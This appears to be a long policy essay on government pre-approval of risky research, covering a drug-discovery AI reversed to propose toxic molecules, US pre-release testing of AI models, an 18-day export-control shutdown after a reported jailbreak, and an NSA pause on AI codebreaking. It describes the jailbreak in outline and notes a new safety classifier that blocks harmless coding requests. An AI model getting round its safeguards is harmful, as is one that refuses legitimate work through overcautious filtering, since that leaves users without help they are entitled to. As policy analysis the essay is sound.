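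A company that promises not to sue researchers can waive its own claims but not the criminal law, so even a generous promise would not protect someone testing a model for child abuse images. A careful researcher studying a model's biases needs the company's promise, the Justice Department's policy and the Copyright Office's reading of section 1201, each of which came from a different body for a different purpose. Many people presumably test models anyway without any complaint, but there is no way to count those who considered these protections and chose another subject.

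### A drug company reverses its toxicity filter

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to propose molecules for new medicines. Its software scored each candidate for likely toxicity and steered away from the dangerous ones. In 2021 its scientists reversed that preference to see what would happen. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and new compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic.

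Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described this in a short paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They had made none of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity is far from a weapon that someone can manufacture, store and use. But the result had some credibility because the program had found VX, a real nerve agent, along with the untested molecules.

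According to the paper, the idea came from an invitation to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company received it from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which runs a conference on scientific developments that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The scientists wrote that they had never thought about misuse before. They had worked with these tools for years, but they worked on computers and associated security with people who handled germs and poisons.

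The paper describes no request to a regulator before the experiment, and it is hard to say which regulator the scientists could have asked. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons and restricts making certain chemicals, but a list of molecules on a company's server does not amount to either. The scientists' contact with arms control experts came after the program had run, through the conference and through writing the paper with their two co-authors, Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London.

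Officials approached the researchers before the researchers had thought of a question to ask, which reverses the usual order. The open invitation to consider misuse achieved more than most licensing schemes would have, since no scheme could have required an application from people who did not think their work was dangerous. It also prompted the experiment. Had the company asked Spiez Laboratory whether to run the program or only describe the possibility in a talk, someone there might have suggested the talk. The researchers wrote that they had crossed a grey moral boundary by showing how easily the program could be misused.

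They proposed several measures for their field, including ethics training for students, controlled access to models and a hotline for reporting to the authorities anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine. A company wondering whether to run such an experiment itself would instead need an office that answers questions in advance, and none existed for chemistry done entirely on a computer.

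## Government review of AI models before release, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreements, the institute would receive the companies' major new models before and after release, study what they could do and suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

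The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Specialists from other agencies took part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

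Neither announcement mentions any power to stop a release. In that respect the scheme resembled the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, in which the government saw papers early and authors could ignore its advice. CAISI had better evidence, though, because it could run a model to find out what others could do with it, while someone reading a manuscript has to guess.

### The order of 2 June 2026

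On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how compulsory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The signed order gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangements:

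1. Classified tests would measure how good a model was at hacking, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers could ask the government whether a model they were still building would count.
3. They could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

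The second item is a kind of jurisdiction ruling, which developers would need because the tests are secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that companies might not know in advance whether a model met the threshold, and that nobody outside government could comment on the criteria. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but bad at breaking into computers would not meet the threshold.

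The order's wording puts the 30 days before the release to partners, though most news reports placed them before public release. A company that usually starts with a few chosen customers would therefore have to show the government its model earlier than those reports implied. The order sets no deadline for a verdict and does not explain what follows a bad one. A company that waited out the 30 days would have neither default approval nor a safe harbour, and the order creates no right enforceable in court.

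The best-known clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from finding a licensing power in that section, but it does not take away their powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according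 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

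Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the call was an ultimatum after the talks had failed. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

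The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national, including its own employees. The government treated giving a foreign national access as a deemed export, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian student in Ohio as well as a customer in Paris. Americans at home could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The company switched off both models for everyone.

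Commerce said it acted because of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a 2018 power over emerging technologies and a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear. It found no precedent for using a rule tied to particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

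Looking up the law beforehand would not have warned Anthropic. Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about remote use of software, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued advisory opinions that such use is not an export if the user doesn't receive the source code or technology. All three opinions were still on its website, and the industry had relied on them for years. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

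### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In its first statement, the company said the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then the company had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

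Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a system's defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, but much of their criticism was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that dealing with the company had created a lack of trust. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody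 could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build for any model.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. If weaker models can do the same thing, switching off Fable does not reduce what hackers can do. It would have been more reasonable to worry that outsiders had found a flaw within three days, that worse ones might follow, and that the company seemed unconcerned. Anthropic says the letter did not give these reasons.

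The jailbreak also cannot explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. An earlier dispute over access probably explains it. That spring the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off access quickly when the government asked. But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that they cite. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance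 or fully autonomous weapons.

### Partial release and withdrawal

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that Sunday and met officials almost every day, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that let more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable. Mythos 5 came back before Fable, despite being less protected, because the government knew who would be using it.

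On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common testing standard for the industry. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some of those requests will come from programmers trying to make software safer.

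Anthropic reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards in place when the letter arrived and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the 18 days offline seem to have improved security only slightly, and the main change was in how closely Anthropic would work with the government afterward.

### What Anthropic's earlier cooperation bought

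A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received the government's approval to release Fable. Axios's source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. The difference would matter a great deal under a rule of default approval, but it mattered little here because neither approval nor silence bound the Commerce Department, and the office that had tested the model was not the one that sent the letter.

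Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, explained the procedure to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without those departments' formal agreement, and it sent this one without an interagency review. It was therefore easier for the government to impose the requirement than it would have been for Anthropic to get a licence.

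Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and said the government made its own assessments, which was CAISI's job. But the ultimatum came only about a day after Jassy's call. If CAISI's months of access informed the decision, it is odd that the government gave Anthropic no technical findings, only what the company described as "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

Cooperation may have helped more once the crisis began, when the two sides had something specific to work on. Anthropic had been in contact with government testers for almost two years, and its engineers could meet with them by the weekend. A small company with no contacts in Washington would probably have waited longer than 18 days, and a university group might have given up.

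The dispute lasted partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Like the tenfold growth limit in EcoHealth's grant, such a scale lets both sides agree in advance on what should trigger a stop, though companies that write their own scale have an interest in setting the threshold high.

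### OpenAI agrees to wait

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI in late June to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities and said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

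OpenAI complied, sending officials the names of proposed customers and receiving feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. On 26 June it opened a limited preview of the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models. OpenAI reported that Sol had found bugs in two web browsers but had not managed to build a complete working attack on its own, which kept it below the level the company treats as critical. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI also objected that the arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

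CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to launch, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the companies alone decided when to release their models.

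OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown the government their models in advance, but OpenAI had a much easier time, probably because of timing. The government raised its concerns about GPT-5.6 before anyone was using it, so the delay cost OpenAI two weeks of sales but didn't cut off any customers. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued with the government.

### Licensing without law, or quick expert review?

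The White House official's denial is hard to reconcile with what other officials have said. One told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When a congressman asked Kessler what authority the government had to make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary route. After that reply, a lawyer would be foolish to advise a company to rely on the process being voluntary.

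Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the system a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. With no published criteria and no appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the administration was already in a public feud with Anthropic. The restriction on OpenAI's comparable model is some evidence against a simple vendetta. But one company got a private request and the other a threat of prosecution, and without written criteria nobody can check whether the difference was justified.

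The courts have had little chance to help. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June, which may have ended the case before any judge could rule, much as the Dutch government's licence left Fouchier's employer without a ruling.

The case for the system is that it is quick and its reviewers know the subject. OpenAI waited 13 days, while the pathogen policy gives reviewers a nonbinding limit of 90. A Commerce spokesman defended the handling of Anthropic by noting that it took "just two weeks" to reach the partial release. Congress has passed no law on the question, and a model's lead over its rivals may last only a few months. Testers with classified knowledge and a copy of the model without its safeguards can learn things that outside critics cannot.

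GPT-5.6 fits this description fairly well. Fable does not, because the government acted too quickly, responding to a competitor's report within about a day after its own testers had already had the model for weeks. Waiting a week to compare Fable with other models, as Anthropic did afterwards, might have shown that there was no emergency. Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. It wants a statute that gives the government power to block unsafe releases and applies equally to everyone.

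Foreign governments also complain that they have no say in decisions their companies depend on. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that talk of a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without.

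The White House Accord of September 2026, also voluntary, set deadlines for auditors. The June dispute lacked a technical judgement from anyone other than the company and the officials trying to restrain it, and the auditors could supply that kind of judgement if they are independent.

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thought it smart and proactive. The report appeared alongside news that the administration had asked companies to pause their codebreaking work. He did not name the models or the companies, and could not explain why officials keep the practice quiet.

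If VandeHei is right, the public disputes over Fable and GPT-5.6 are not representative of how the system works. The unannounced refusals may have stopped something dangerous, and officials may have good reasons for not describing it. But when refusals are not made public, other developers can't learn from them what to change before submitting their own models, and Congress can't tell whether the reviewers are too strict or too lenient.

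## AI codebreaking research and the NSA, 2026

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers stopped working once cryptography had spread far beyond the few dozen academics who had been writing about it. In 2026 the agency again asked researchers to hold back, but it had only a few companies to persuade, because the results that worried it came from AI models that hardly anyone else could build.

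Cryptographers test a code by trying to break it, and they trust it only after many capable people have failed. Codebreaking research therefore helps defenders as well as attackers. It was especially useful in 2026 because organisations were starting to replace methods such as RSA with "post-quantum" ones, which use different mathematics and should withstand the powerful quantum computers that engineers may one day build.

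### HAWK: the designers hear first

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The other worked only on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

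NIST was considering HAWK as a post-quantum standard, and many people saw it as the successor to Falcon, an earlier signature method, according to the conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Its designers included Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains.

Anthropic shared the attack on HAWK with the designers in June and consulted academics to confirm its findings. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners and discussed the implications with them. On the day it published, it posted the HAWK result to NIST's public mailing list. The designers, who had helped check the attack, withdrew HAWK the next day.

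This is customary in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before publishing. Disclosure went smoothly here partly because nobody depended on HAWK and one cooperative team could withdraw it.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Other models could do similar work. On 20 July, researchers from Anthropic and several universities had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The five models they tested broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and each broke at least six full-strength ones.

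The government read about the HAWK attack early, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company asked any agency before setting the model to work.

### Weaknesses in codes already in use

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

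The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both were adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by staff, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

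The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret. Secrecy about the methods protects everyone who still uses the weak codes, but without the dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies told the government or how long the government waited before it warned the public.

Both companies told the government about a result, but neither has said that it asked before running the tests. A company would not have known before testing which code was at risk, so it is hard to see what it could have asked beyond whether to measure codebreaking ability at all. The answer would probably have been yes, since the June executive order had called for classified tests of how well models could hack.

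The government did get a chance to influence later experiments. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had not yet run the most dangerous experiment when the administration asked them to stop.

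| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic shows the HAWK attack to its designers | Anthropic's own account |
| Summer | Private talks begin between the AI companies and the administration | Unnamed sources |
| 28 and 29 July | Anthropic publishes the attack; the designers withdraw HAWK | Public record |
| "Recent months" before December | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in codes in use and tell the government | Joint statement, without dates |
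| October | Anthropic's codebreaking research stops | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's research comes to a near standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate papers on post-quantum methods | Public record |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning | Public record |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement | Public record |
| 6 December | Reuters reports Google's pause and the NSA's proposed rules | Unnamed sources |

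### How good is the evidence for a pause?

The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption (Constantin 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Three days later *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. By the next day neither the NSA nor the two companies had publicly confirmed or denied the *Times* report (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

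The fullest account is a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request, and one dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places the NSA's order in the week of the public warning, which cannot be right if Anthropic had stopped in October.

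Several news organisations have reported a request, so one was very probably made. The details are much less certain, especially what counted as cryptography research. On 30 November, well into its reported pause, Anthropic published papers examining one of the main families of post-quantum methods. The company may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may never have covered it.

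The companies found the weaknesses through ordinary testing before release. If the pause covers such tests too, a company could release a model without knowing how good it is at breaking codes, and would have to design safeguards without that information.

### A warning without the details

On 2 December the NSA advised the operators of national security systems, such as military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In text quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but it did not identify the systems. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and both AI companies, backed the call the same day.

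The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means. Switching to a better code next year therefore can't protect messages copied this year. The warning added urgency to an existing deadline of 1 January for government systems. The NSA also encouraged operators to build systems that let them replace one algorithm with another, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

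All but a few people had to guess what lay behind the warning. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but could not yet give details. He advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used family of methods. Rumours had spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, and Wheatley reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value.

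Some of this confusion was probably unavoidable. The NSA could not explain the weakness without helping attackers, but if it had said nothing, defenders would have had no reason to hurry. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected and that all three were pleased. Still, if Anthropic's pause followed its discovery, the government knew for at least a month before telling the public.

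### The rules under consideration

The NSA has shared proposed rules with the AI companies, according to the two people who spoke to Reuters. They described three main ideas:

- People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from codebreaking with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

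Reuters could not determine whether the NSA means these as formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Nobody has said publicly whether they would cover a small start-up, a model that anyone can download or a professor who uses a commercial model.

The legal basis is equally unclear. The June executive order cannot provide one, because its section on frontier models disclaims any power to require preclearance. The Commerce Department could use export rules to restrict sharing results with foreign staff, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but it is harder to see how those rules could stop an American from running an experiment in California. Admiral Inman sought a secrecy law for private research in the late 1970s and failed to get it. Unless officials have found a power that nobody has described, the preclearance rules probably depend on the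 companies' consent or on a new law.

The clearance rule would be the most burdensome. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies employ experts from many countries, so they would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to their American staff.

A clearance rule could have made the HAWK attack harder to check. Checking the result was already Anthropic's slowest step, and the team that helped, which included Dutch researchers, had designed HAWK. Anthropic might have needed permission to show them the attack.

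Giving the NSA a first look would be less of a burden, and the companies have in effect already done so. Such a rule might amount to no more than the voluntary scheme of 1981. A rule that let the agency hold a finding indefinitely would be different, and it is unclear from the reports which kind the NSA has in mind. Either rule would also need a definition of "significant".

The limits on customers are closest to existing practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding such safeguards. Those safeguards may also stop legitimate users. An academic who tests a new cipher by asking a model to attack it makes much the same request as a criminal, and the academic is more likely to accept a refusal. The criminal may be able to use a downloadable model instead.

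### Who should decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts the NSA's role. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, so his argument does not extend to AI research in general.

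Altman's view is compatible with the companies' statement, published the day before, which cited the argument that slowing research will not stop adversaries. A person can believe that the government has the right to make a decision and still think it is making a poor one. But saying that the government should decide leaves open which officials would decide, under what law, and what appeals would be available. President Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on superintelligence. Clayton oversees the NSA, so intelligence officials will probably have a large say.

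Critics doubt that the NSA should see the findings first, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that you never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. Defense One (2026) relayed a newspaper's account of officials saying that the NSA was using advanced AI models both to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

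In December the NSA urged people to abandon the weak codes. This counts in its favour, because an agency that both breaks and protects codes might prefer to keep a weakness secret for as long as it could use it. Outsiders still cannot know whether it has kept other findings secret.

### Would stopping the research help?

One argument for a pause is that it would reduce the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worry China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and a pause would keep them from producing more results that could be stolen. Limiting further work to a small team, as the NSA reportedly asked, would also reduce the number of people who could leak it. Restricting access would protect existing results as well, which a pause would not.

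*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the best-known case against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that codes have become strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

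Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed alongside her essay. That gives her a reason to reassure readers about encryption in general, but no obvious reason to oppose a pause. Soghoian made the same point about foreign rivals more bluntly, saying there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

They are surely right in the long run, but a government might be satisfied with a delay of a few months if defenders used the time. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the rivals are. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong reasons to hurry, expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement. Most organisations will presumably take longer. If the 90-day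 estimates are right, a rival could find the same weaknesses before even these two companies have finished.

The 90-day estimate is about models in general, though, and the secret could last longer if breaking a real code takes more computing power than a rival can spare. But the HAWK attack cost only about $100,000, so not every discovery of this kind requires a giant budget.

The pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Reuters' sources said it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. These sources seem to sympathise with the researchers, and the NSA did not respond to Reuters, so the agency's reasons are known mainly from VandeHei's brief account.

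Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument for the research that led to the December warning, since without that research fewer people would now be replacing the weak codes. It is less convincing as a reason to keep attacking the same codes. Once defenders know they must replace a method, a better attack on it tells them little more, except perhaps how quickly they must move, and it gives a thief something more valuable to steal.

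Research on the replacements is different because governments and companies are urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and a flaw in those would do much less harm if found now than after the move. HAWK failed while it was still a candidate, so its designers could withdraw it. Goldwasser judged that the attack in Anthropic's November papers would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems, which is useful to know when choosing a replacement. A pause limited to codes that people are already abandoning would reduce the risk of theft without stopping this work. Neither the NSA nor the companies have said whether the current pause makes that distinction.

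## What asking first costs, and how it could be set up for AI experiments

Most evidence about the drawbacks of asking first comes from single delays at single organisations, such as the pause in Anthropic's codebreaking research. A few researchers have measured how comparable rules affected a whole field. They studied wartime inventions, dangerous germs, medical devices and financial start-ups, so their results are only a rough guide to how AI laboratories would behave.

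### Four attempts to count the cost

During the Second World War the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 inventions, about one for every 25 applications. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared patenting before and after the war among companies that had received at least one order. Companies that had a larger share of their wartime applications kept secret were more likely to stop patenting in the fields where they had received orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among companies with fewer than 20 earlier patents and among those without a contract from the government's wartime research office.

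The orders also held up other people's work. Because they ended in 1945, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from early 1945 stayed secret for only months. Among companies without research contracts, Gross found that inventions kept secret briefly were nearly 15% more likely to be cited in a later patent than those kept secret longer, after allowing for field and year. The difference came from inventions of the next three or four years and then faded, so secrecy seems to have held back follow-up work for a few years but not permanently. The orders did keep ideas from spreading, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents spread through books and other patents only from 1945.

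Patent counts look the same whether a company stopped inventing or kept inventing in secret. Gross leans towards lost invention because small companies reacted most, whereas large ones would probably have been quicker to switch to trade secrets. This inference is reasonable but indirect. The distinction matters a great deal for safety, because a weapon design kept secret might still cause harm, unlike one that was dropped.

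After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required American laboratories to register if they held any of a list of dangerous germs and toxins, and required their staff to pass security checks. Dias and colleagues (2010) counted research papers on two of the listed germs, anthrax and Ebola, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium, for comparison. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports how many papers appeared for each million dollars of research funding:

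| Germ | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the listed germs had become two to five times as expensive, but research on the unlisted germ became more expensive too. After allowing for that, the rules could explain at most about a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola and a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax. Even these figures are probably too high, because funding surged after the letters and because, as Morse points out, the study did not account for the kind of research people were doing or the price of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories.

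The total number of papers on both germs rose, and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists told Dias and colleagues that partnerships continued but had become slower and more tedious, because the rules restricted who could receive the organisms. Morse helped design the first version of the rules in the 1990s, so he has some stake in how they are judged. Still, in a survey he cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these germs, though many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

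American companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a high-risk medical device. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School used approvals from 1977 to 2007 to measure the delay for first applicants. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second. The published version (2017) put the cost of that delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

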